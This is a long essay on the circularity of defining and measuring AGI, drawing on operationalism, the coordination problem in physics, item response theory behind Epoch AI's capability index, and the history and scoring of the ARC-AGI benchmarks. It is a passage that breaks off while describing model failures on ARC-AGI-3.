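# How AI research defines both its goal and its measure of progress: the problem of circularity

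## How a field comes to define both its goal and its measure of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build one. Researchers disagree about what exactly would qualify and how to tell whether today's systems are getting closer. These disagreements are connected because much the same community sets the goal and writes the tests. A test can come to seem trustworthy because it fits an idea of general intelligence, even though that idea has little exact content apart from the test. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of circularity for more than a century, mostly in physics. Physicists found ways to work with it, but it is more troubling in AI.

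In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. (It scored 62.7% with a plainer *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test.) Although the test has AGI in its name, ARC Prize's announcement of the result, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, includes the words "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, had already said when it launched the test that a near-perfect result would not prove AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, said the same in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*.

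### Target, measure and benchmark

A field's *target* is the phenomenon it is trying to produce or understand, which here is general intelligence. A *measure* is a procedure whose results people treat as evidence of how close the target is. The most common kind of measure in AI is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark. The ARC Prize foundation states its target, AGI, separately and defines it as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

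ARC Prize's position is at least consistent if the target is kept separate from the measure. Humans can learn an enormous range of skills, and the games sample only a small part of it. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. A perfect score on them would not show whether a system can learn the rest.

The position would be a contradiction only under an *operational definition* of AGI, one that identifies the property with the result of a stated test procedure. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed such definitions for physics in 1927, defining length, for example, as the result of laying rigid rods end to end. If "AGI" meant "scores above 95% on ARC-AGI-3", Astra would be an AGI by definition, but the test could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists this automatic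 reliability among the problems that led most philosophers to avoid the approach.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on power and injustice in AI evaluation, uses a scheme from the social sciences that separates the steps between a loose idea and a score. The background concept is everything that different people mean by a term such as "mathematical ability". The systematised concept is one explicit definition that somebody has chosen for a purpose. The instrument is the test itself, and the measurements are the scores. Researchers are supposed to check the instrument against the systematised concept to assess its *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers say it measures. According to critics whom the paper cites, computer scientists have mostly supplied neither a clear definition nor evidence of validity. When the explicit definition is missing,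 the test tends to take its place, and people learn what "reasoning" means from whatever the reasoning benchmark contains.

ARC Prize explicitly defines its target. But researchers can't say that a benchmark falls short of the target unless they already know something about the target, and much of what anyone knows about machine intelligence comes from earlier benchmarks.

### The coordination problem

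Physicists faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. Philosophers call it the problem of coordination: how to coordinate a theoretical quantity with the procedures that measure it. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, uses mass as an example. To establish a theory of mass, scientists must test its predictions, which requires a reliable way to measure mass. But to know that a method is reliable, they need a theory of how mass relates to force and motion.

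The circle is easiest to see in an experiment. Under Newton's second law, a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass (a = F/m), so the same push should give a trolley of twice the mass half the acceleration. To test this, a physicist can measure the accelerations with a ruler and a clock, but must also know that one trolley has twice the mass of the other.

The physicist then puts the trolleys on a balance and finds that two copies of the small one hold the large one level. A balance compares the downward forces on its pans, so it compares masses only if gravity pulls on bodies in proportion to their mass, which is itself a piece of theory about mass and force. It would be worse to push each trolley with a known force and compute its mass as m = F/a. The computed mass would fit the law whatever the acceleration, so that push could not test the law.

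One traditional response to this circularity was to declare some of the links between theory and measurement true by definition, so they needed no testing. Tal describes a newer response, which he credits mainly to the philosophers Hasok Chang and Bas van Fraassen, who accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. The questions "What is mass?" and "What counts as measuring mass?" can't be answered separately, but scientists can improve both answers together, as they did with temperature. They can tell that the answers have improved if theory and instruments fit together better than before.

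The trolleys show why such a fit matters. The physicist can compare them on a balance, push them with a weak spring and then a strong one, or let them collide. Each method relies on some theory, but not on exactly the same part of it, and no definition guarantees that they will all give the ratio of two to one. The results could therefore have differed, which makes their agreement a successful test.

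Kellen argues in *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology* that the problem with measuring mass arises wherever researchers infer a quantity they cannot observe directly, and that psychology has progressed slowly partly because researchers have failed to acknowledge it. General intelligence is such a quantity. A theory of it needs a trustworthy test, and trusting the test requires some account of what general intelligence is and how it shows in behaviour. *Position* (2025) applies this second requirement to AI research, arguing that an evaluation should rest on an explicit theory of the capability in question.

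### Why AI is a harder case than physics

Mass existed before anyone had a theory of it, and a bad theory would eventually have conflicted with how objects move. Generally intelligent machines, by contrast, are what AI researchers are trying to create, and the field was named before anyone had said what such a machine would have to be. The proposal for the 1956 workshop, in which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence", did not try to define it, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early researchers instead worked on particular capabilities, such as problem-solving and the use of language, and treated these as stand-ins for intelligence.

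The goal has since shifted. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI at first meant a computer able to do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing cars. Most of the field later narrowed this to tasks that people do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Slow progress in robotics, rather than any discovery about intelligence, prompted the narrowing.

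A field can try to build something that has never existed without running into this problem. Onlookers at the first flights could see whether a machine had left the ground without needing a theory of flight. General intelligence can't be confirmed just by looking. In 2023, a research team claimed to have observed "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the two sides of the argument that followed largely agreed on what the model had done and disagreed on whether it counted.

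Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, or "our only proof point", as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts it. The foundation studied 458 people to find out how well humans do on its games. This is sensible, but a single example is a thin basis for calibration. Human intelligence comes with a small working memory, a body and a long childhood, and studying humans alone cannot settle which of these a general intelligence must have. There is also no agreed way to add abilities together, as there is for lengths, which can be added by laying rods end to end. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the theoretical basis for combining the attributes of AI systems, or even putting them in order, can be tenuous.

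AI companies also influence the tests used to measure their systems. According to Science News, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had access to its dataset while developing o3, and then cited the model's score on it. The company also disputed the test conditions of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by not letting it retain its reasoning as a game went on. The complaint has some merit, since a person playing the games remembers the last move and the reason for it. In September ARC Prize said it would report results under both conditions from then on, but it still holds that a future AGI should be able to manage with the plainer harness. That is a judgement about the goal, and results on the games alone cannot establish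 whether it is correct.

The last difference is that AI systems change in response to their tests, whereas weighing a stone doesn't change it. Developers, often in large numbers, work on AI systems to raise their scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition on an earlier version of the test drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest. Frieder compressed an openly available language model to fit the hardware that the rules allowed. The system kept files of confirmed and rejected hypotheses about each game's rules. One chosen submission in each track also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to adjust the model. None of the training used the test games, so the scores are legitimate. But Frieder tuned the system in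 dozens of ways to this one contest, and the scores don't show how much of its ability would carry over to a different sort of problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise warns that high scores on a benchmark that developers aim at may reflect leaked test data, tricks specific to the benchmark or concentrated effort, rather than general ability.

### Circular definition, circular validation and feedback

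Critics of AI testing often call it circular, a word that can mean quite different things. A *circular definition* explains a term in terms of itself. A dictionary that defines "brave" as "having courage" and "courage" as "what brave people have" is useless to a reader who knows neither word. "An AGI is a machine with general intelligence" is not much better. The fault is logical, so fixing it takes a better definition, not an experiment.

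*Circular validation* occurs when a test and a theory are each the evidence for the other. In an old story, a soldier fires a cannon every day at noon by the clock in a watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets that clock by the cannon. The two always agree, but their agreement is no evidence that either is right, and it can hide a growing error. *Clock and cannon at noon story* (Cook, 2014), a post to a mailing list on precise timekeeping, quotes another member's estimate that with the cannon a mile off, "noon" would fall around tea time after ten years. Sound takes nearly five seconds to travel a mile, and a delay of five seconds a day adds up to about five hours over ten years.

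The inference is at fault here, because agreement that would occur whatever the true time was is not evidence of the time. An independent check, such as a sundial, would fix this, and science often has such checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand as they get hotter. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, but the experimenter can first check it against a gas thermometer of a kind that does not presuppose the law of thermal expansion. Circular validation is therefore a logical fault only when nothing outside the circle bears on the question. In AI, it takes the form of a *definitional loop*, in which researchers make the target precise by pointing to the measure and justify the measure by its fit with the target.

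*Feedback* means that measuring a thing changes it. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who wear a pedometer walk more, particularly if they can read the count. This involves no error in reasoning, and the pedometer may have counted every step correctly. French and colleagues stress that such reactions do not by themselves bias a medical trial. If both groups wear the same device and respond to it equally, the comparison between them can still be valid. But if the treatment itself includes a pedometer, an untreated group that wears one for measurement is getting part of the treatment, and the trial will tend to understate the benefit. The size of the risk from feedback therefore depends on the case. Feedback may even be welcome, as when a doctor hands out pedometers to get patients to walk more.

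Recent papers on AI testing use "circularity" for different items on this list. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, warns that a benchmark becomes circular, or soon too easy, if its makers set its difficulty by how humans or current AI systems perform. This is a worry about validation, because the scale comes from the things it is supposed to measure. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, uses "circularity problem" for a kind of feedback in which evaluation gradually reshapes the capability being tested. An independent check, like the gas thermometer, addresses the worry about validation but protects much less against feedback, because developers can start training towards the new check as well.

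## Defining ability by the tests that measure it

The simplest way to make a measure match its target is to define the target by the measure. If "general intelligence" just means a high score on a chosen test, nobody has to ask whether the test measures it. A psychologist and a physicist each proposed a definition of this kind in the 1920s, and both had better reasons than the idea alone suggests.

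### Length, intelligence and thinking

Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, was reacting to Einstein, who had asked how anyone could find out whether two distant events happen at the same time and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Physicists had assumed that the answer was the same for every observer. Bridgman thought they could have been prepared for this discovery if they had defined their concepts by what they do when they apply them, instead of by properties they take for granted. His definition of length by how rods are laid was one case of a general rule: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

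Bridgman's laboratory work gave him another reason. As Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all known gauges broke down. He had to decide what "pressure" meant at levels nobody could yet measure.

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point, to be widened as evidence came in, and regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word than "intelligence". The narrow definition helped him respond to public alarm over US Army tests that had put the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen. Boring answered that the figure applied only to what the tests test (some competent army surgeons had scored low), and that skill and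 knowledge presumably go on growing through adult life.

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* seems to take a similar approach. Turing declines to answer the question "Can machines think?" by defining "think", because a definition that followed ordinary usage would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaces it with a question about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he cannot see, and tries to work out which is which. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

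Turing did not quite define thinking by the imitation game. He called the question of whether a machine could do well in the game "closely related" to the question of whether machines can think, which would be odd if the two meant the same. An operational definition would also require that whatever passes the test thinks and whatever fails it does not. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. At most, then, he treated success as sufficient for thinking, not as necessary. He also set no pass mark. His well-known figure, that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, was a forecast for about the year 2000.

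### The argument in premises

Bridgman's case for operational definitions comes down to something like this:

- A scientific term is usable only if people can find out whether, or how much, it applies to a given thing.
- They find this out by carrying out some procedure.
- Anything else they put into the term's meaning makes no difference to what they find, and may match nothing in nature. Newton's absolute time, which flows evenly whatever happens, was Bridgman's example.
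- So the term should mean the procedure and nothing more.

Defining ability by a test appeals to AI researchers because the phrase "broad ability at or above human level" doesn't specify how to measure it, and people who interpret it differently reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A pass mark on a named test would settle the disagreement quickly.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, at least for a laboratory science. The weak premise is that the rest of a term's meaning makes no difference. People know more about length than how to measure it. They know, for example, that a longer plank bridges a wider ditch and that a longer road takes more time to walk at the same pace. This knowledge affects what they find, because it lets them notice when a ruler is faulty. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his statement about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of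 context".

### A test that cannot be wrong

A story that Chang tells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what is lost when a test is reliable by definition.

The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He had noticed that clay shrinks at such heats, so he used the amount of shrinkage as his measure. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale put his air furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell objected that the scale also put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, although anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Melting it took far too little extra fuel and draught to account for such a jump. Daniell could object without a rival thermometer because he knew roughly how fires heat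 things. If "temperature" had meant only the shrinkage of clay, he would have had no grounds for his objection.

Suppose the answers to a mathematics benchmark leak into a model's training data and the model memorises them. If mathematical ability is defined as whatever the benchmark measures, then the model has acquired mathematical ability, and the leak doesn't count as a flaw in the benchmark.

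An operationalist can reply that experiments cannot refute definitions. Nobody tests whether a metre is a hundred centimetres. The empirical work comes afterwards, when researchers find out what the defined quantity is related to. Boring proposed to do this by correlating test scores with other performances. If scores on the leaked test predicted nothing else, psychologists would drop the definition as useless rather than false.

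This is a good reply, but it gives up the original idea. A researcher who drops a test because high scorers can't do other mathematics is relying on a wider notion of mathematical ability than the test supplied. Later psychologists openly accepted this. They used operational definitions provisionally to fix part of a term's meaning, and judged whether a test was valid by checking it against the rest of that meaning. The reply also makes it much less interesting to announce that a system is an AGI, because until researchers have established what the test scores correlate with, the announcement only reports a test score.

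### One quantity or several

If a concept is just the set of operations used to measure it, then two different sets of operations are two different concepts, and Bridgman accepted this. A surveyor measures a large field by sighting along beams of light and calculating from the angles, rather than by laying rods across it. Bridgman thought that, strictly, the result should have a different name from a length measured with rods, which Tal illustrates with the names "length-1" and "length-2". The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would multiply concepts endlessly, when the aim of science is a simple and unified account.

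On Bridgman's view, each version of a benchmark and each harness would define its own kind of intelligence, so the kinds would multiply quickly. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would measure two different things rather than give two estimates of one ability. This may be the most useful part of his view for AI. He worried about whether it matters how a physicist jumps onto a moving tram to measure it, and insisted that only experiment can show that such a detail is harmless. In AI testing, many such details have turned out to matter.

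Bridgman replied to the charge of fragmentation that scientists may, in practice, keep one name for two procedures as long as the results agree, within experimental error, wherever both can be applied. He added that they should remember that the name covers two procedures, since better instruments may one day show a difference between the results.

AI tests can be compared in this way because the same model can take many of them. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For benchmarks in different categories, the median was 0.68. This agreement is substantial but weaker than the kind Bridgman had in mind, since two ways of measuring a field do more than tend to put fields in the same order. Part of the agreement may also come from comparing weak models with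 strong ones, since a company that spends more on a model usually improves it at many things.

The reply also needs an overlap, and sometimes there isn't one. Bridgman discussed two very small lengths, the spacing of atoms in a crystal and the diameter of the electron. Physicists had worked out the spacing from X-ray experiments and a theory of light. They couldn't check it with a rod, but they could use it with the crystal's density to calculate the weight of its atoms, and then successfully predict the densities of other crystals containing the same atoms. The electron's diameter was a worse case. Its value came from equations of electrodynamics that nobody had verified at that scale, and verifying them would have required lengths obtained without the equations. Bridgman called this a vicious circle. It is the same coordination problem that his book was supposed to solve.

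### Passing without the ability

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the best-known counterexample to test-based definitions of intelligence. He imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long typed conversation test. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. After each remark the judge types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

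Block's machine would do as well as its programmers' list of answers, but it works nothing out. Block concluded that the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers, and that the capacity to give sensible answers is therefore not the same as intelligence. This counts against strict operational definitions and also threatens the weaker claim, which Turing kept, that passing the test is enough for intelligence.

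Nobody could build the machine. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the list would have to cover 10^60 histories, while the Earth contains about 10^50 atoms. But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. An operationalist could consistently call the machine intelligent, but few people who want to know whether a machine is intelligent would be satisfied with that answer. A more promising reply is to change the test, for example by limiting memory or by using problems that the programmers could not have foreseen. But the reason for these changes is that looking up answers does not seem intelligent, and that judgment does not come from the original test.

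Real systems raise a milder version of the problem. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that a system can pass a test by a method that works only for that test or by one that works generally, and that passing does not show which method it used. One of his examples is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. It could also use the fact that each domino covers one dark and one light square, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods give the right answer on this board, but only the colouring argument settles larger boards without a new search.

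Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy to infer a system's method from its success. He is right that the inference is not deductively valid, since "a general intelligence would pass" and "this system passed" do not together imply that the system is a general intelligence. But evidence rarely works by deduction. If a system also passes on boards of many sizes, chosen after its training ended, a method specific to one board becomes a poor explanation for its success. Recent results count against Roitblat's further claim that language models cannot solve insight problems with no known answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI results a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Roitblat's point about single tests still holds, and it is a reason to use many tests.

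### One hidden ability behind many tests

Boring had already seen how to fix this circularity. He wrote that no test measures pure intelligence, because each also requires some special ability, such as arithmetic. But scores on different tests are partly correlated, and he took intelligence to be the common factor behind them. On this view, researchers infer the ability from the pattern of scores across many tests rather than equating it with the score on any one.

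Psychologists later developed this into item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted the theory to AI under the name "benchmark stitching", and Epoch AI now publishes the results as its Epoch Capabilities Index. The aim was to follow progress over many years, which no single benchmark allows. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores come so near the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. A harder test then replaces the old one, but their scores are not on a common scale.

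The model has one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the AI system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The curve is logistic, shaped like a flattened S. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a system one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and two units above, 88%. The slope controls how sharply a benchmark separates systems whose ability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with 0.21. A system has to gain about 35 points on Epoch's index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

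Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tests' difficulties beforehand, so the researchers estimate both from the same scores. This resembles the watchmaker and the cannon, except that here the equation can fail to fit the data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and only 253 numbers to estimate, so there may be no set of abilities and difficulties that reproduces the scores. Not every model took every test, but the tests they share connect their results. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test link all three tests.

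The repair resolves some of the objections to a single defining test. An individual benchmark can now be a bad measure of the common ability, because its scores may not fit the curve. Different tests can also measure the same quantity, provided that one set of abilities fits them all. The repair is less helpful against the objection from Block's machine, because the estimated ability still depends only on scores. A system that had looked up the answers to all 38 benchmarks would rank highest.

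### Why the scale has no natural zero

Suppose two models score 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. A difficulty of 0 with abilities of 1 and 2 fits these scores as well as a difficulty of 5 with abilities of 6 and 7, because only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the equation. The better model has twice the ability of the other in the first case and about 17% more in the second, so neither ratio is a finding about the models. The unit is also arbitrary, since abilities of 2 and 4 with a difficulty of 0 would give the same scores if the slope were one half.

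Temperature in Celsius has the same feature. As Tal notes, an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero is a convention. Ho and colleagues set their zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI now sets its scale by assigning 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and it says that a value on its own means nothing. No number on the index therefore marks AGI, and the fit would provide no reason to put the threshold at 200 rather than 180.

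Comparisons between gaps in ability are safer, but they depend on the curve used to convert benchmark scores into ability. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark, the logistic curve places them at equally spaced abilities of 0, 1 and 2. A straight line would make the first gap about 1.5 times as large as the second. Tests of varied difficulty could in principle show which curve is better, but when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about as well as the logistic curve. Epoch AI describes a ten-point gain as equally impressive in theory anywhere on its scale, but this depends on a choice of curve that the scores have not settled.

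### What the scores can refute

The scores could have contradicted the claim that one ability lies behind them, but they largely fit it. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on average. A better check uses results that played no part in the fit. The evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to relate ability to time horizon, and kept the rest for validation. They report that ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

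On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, however, the fit predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models worse. These errors suggest a second ability, or at least a difference in what the two companies trained for. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this second dimension "Claudiness". Models high on it are good at carrying out tasks as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. The dimension is only borderline statistically, while the one common component is very large.

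Other researchers have found different numbers of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three hidden factors in language models' scores with another from the same year that found one. The blog attributes the conflict to analysts using tests that were not diverse enough. If that is right, the number of abilities researchers find depends partly on the tests they start with.

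### What depends on the choice of tests

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Model A scores 88% in mathematics and 50% in office work, and Model B scores the reverse. To keep the sums simple, we fix every difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and give each model the single ability that best fits its scores. Both models average 69%, so they tie with an ability of 0.80.

Adding a second mathematics test, on which both models score as they did on the first, raises A's average to 75% and its ability to 1.12. B's average falls to 63% and its ability to 0.52. A now leads by 0.6 units, although neither model has changed and nobody has learned anything new about either. For comparison, Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their own scale.

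Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone splits one benchmark arbitrarily into two, their method in effect gives it double weight. Using individual questions instead of whole benchmarks would fix this, since splitting a test does not create new questions. But someone would still have to decide how many of the questions should be mathematics.

In a real fit the slopes can also vary, which can make matters worse. A benchmark whose scores do not follow the common ability tends to get a shallow slope, so it counts for little. Epoch AI describes this as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. This is a sensible way to treat a noisy test, but a good test of something the other tests leave out would look much the same. For example, if one test of tact is included with thirty tests of mathematics, the method may treat tact as noise.

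Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depend on particular benchmarks by repeating the fit 100 times with some benchmarks dropped at random. The estimated rate of progress changed little, with a median of 0.54 units a year and 95% of the estimates between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend does not depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But every smaller set came from the same collection, so the check can't show what the whole collection lacks. Ho and colleagues think the collection is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

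Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating AI capabilities. (Google DeepMind funded the work by Ho and colleagues, and the two papers share an author.) That seems fair if the question is how future models will score on similar tests. Treating the common factor as general intelligence itself is a different matter. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These aims are reasonable, but choosing "economically valuable" tests already assumes a view of what AI is for, and choosing "widely used" ones leaves part of the selection to the field whose progress the index is meant to track. A group that cared more about nursing or teaching would choose other tests, and might get a different ranking from an equally good fit.

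## Defining the goal as what machines cannot yet do

An old habit in thinking about AI is to define intelligence as whatever people can do and machines can't. Under this definition, a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it, so the goal moves further away as machines approach it. When a test defines the goal instead, a system can reach the goal by passing the test.

### The AI effect

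Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". People now call this pattern the AI effect.

Hofstadter attributes the changing definition of intelligence to pride. As Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* summarizes his view, people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine acquires an ability that had seemed uniquely human, then dismiss that ability as mechanical so that humans remain special. Chess was treated as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and afterwards it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result received little news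 coverage. The article also traces the idea of AGI to these changing definitions. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and it caught on because it shifted attention from winning at single games to competence in many fields.

### Moving the goalposts, or learning from a surprise

A less cynical possibility is that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence because a machine's success has shown them that the task needs less intelligence than they thought. Both explanations predict that people will lose interest in chess once a computer wins, so the loss of interest doesn't show which one is right.

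A winning machine's other abilities are better evidence of general intelligence than the win itself. People cared about chess because strong human players can also think about other things, and they expected the same of a strong machine. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. Hofstadter's guess was wrong, and people were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

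The indifference to the Turing test is harder to excuse in this way, because the language models that pass it can also translate, write software and explain physics. A friend of the Scientific American writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence. They probably would have, but they would have been relying on their experience of humans, among whom anyone who can discuss physics can also pick up a simple new game. In the spring of 2026 the leading language models could discuss physics but could not pick up such a game. An observer from 1995 would therefore have overestimated them, and examining them more closely was still informative. By the autumn the best models could do both, which removed that reason for discounting them.

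Statements made in advance are also useful evidence, because someone who says beforehand what a success would show, and keeps to it afterwards, has not changed the standard. The ARC Prize Foundation is an interesting case because it openly replaces its tests when machines pass them.

### Three editions of one test

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition does not mention what machines currently fail at, but ARC Prize's tests depend on those failures. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, a gap it calls "definitionally a moving target". *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the design guideline as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

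The AI researcher François Chollet published the first edition of the ARC benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024. That year, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a large language model would reach 80% within a year. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% in an expensive run.

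ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and an average task took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post from that spring, puts the average person's score at 60%. By December the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, and ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for a system that made a model refine its answers repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

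ARC Prize also had a good reason to replace these editions that did not depend on the scores. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a task given as bare numbers, correctly named the colours that ARC tasks assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, so its score no longer reflected only how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much this training had raised the scores.

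### How ARC-AGI-3 turns a game into a score

The third edition, released in March 2026, has 135 small games, 25 of them public. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. They have to work out even the aim for themselves. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also rejected levels that random key-pressing would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

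ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to try candidate games in 90-minute sessions. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it solved every level on first contact. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score for a level is then

level score = (human baseline / actions the AI used)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An AI can earn slight extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

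ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum commenter called this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its metric to get the result it wanted. The complaint is partly right, because a typical person would not score 100%. A game can count as solvable by humans even if eight of ten people fail it, and the baseline leaves out everyone who did not finish.

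However, the machines scored low mainly because they failed to finish levels, not because the metric penalizes slow play. ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a model that finished every level within that limit would score at least 4%, the square of one fifth. The four leading models at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. momom2 also objected that the score can't register superhuman play. That is nearly true, but the action counts behind the score can show such play, and within six months they did.

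### From under 1% to 100%

In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level by luck with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory on the second level, which required the real rule.

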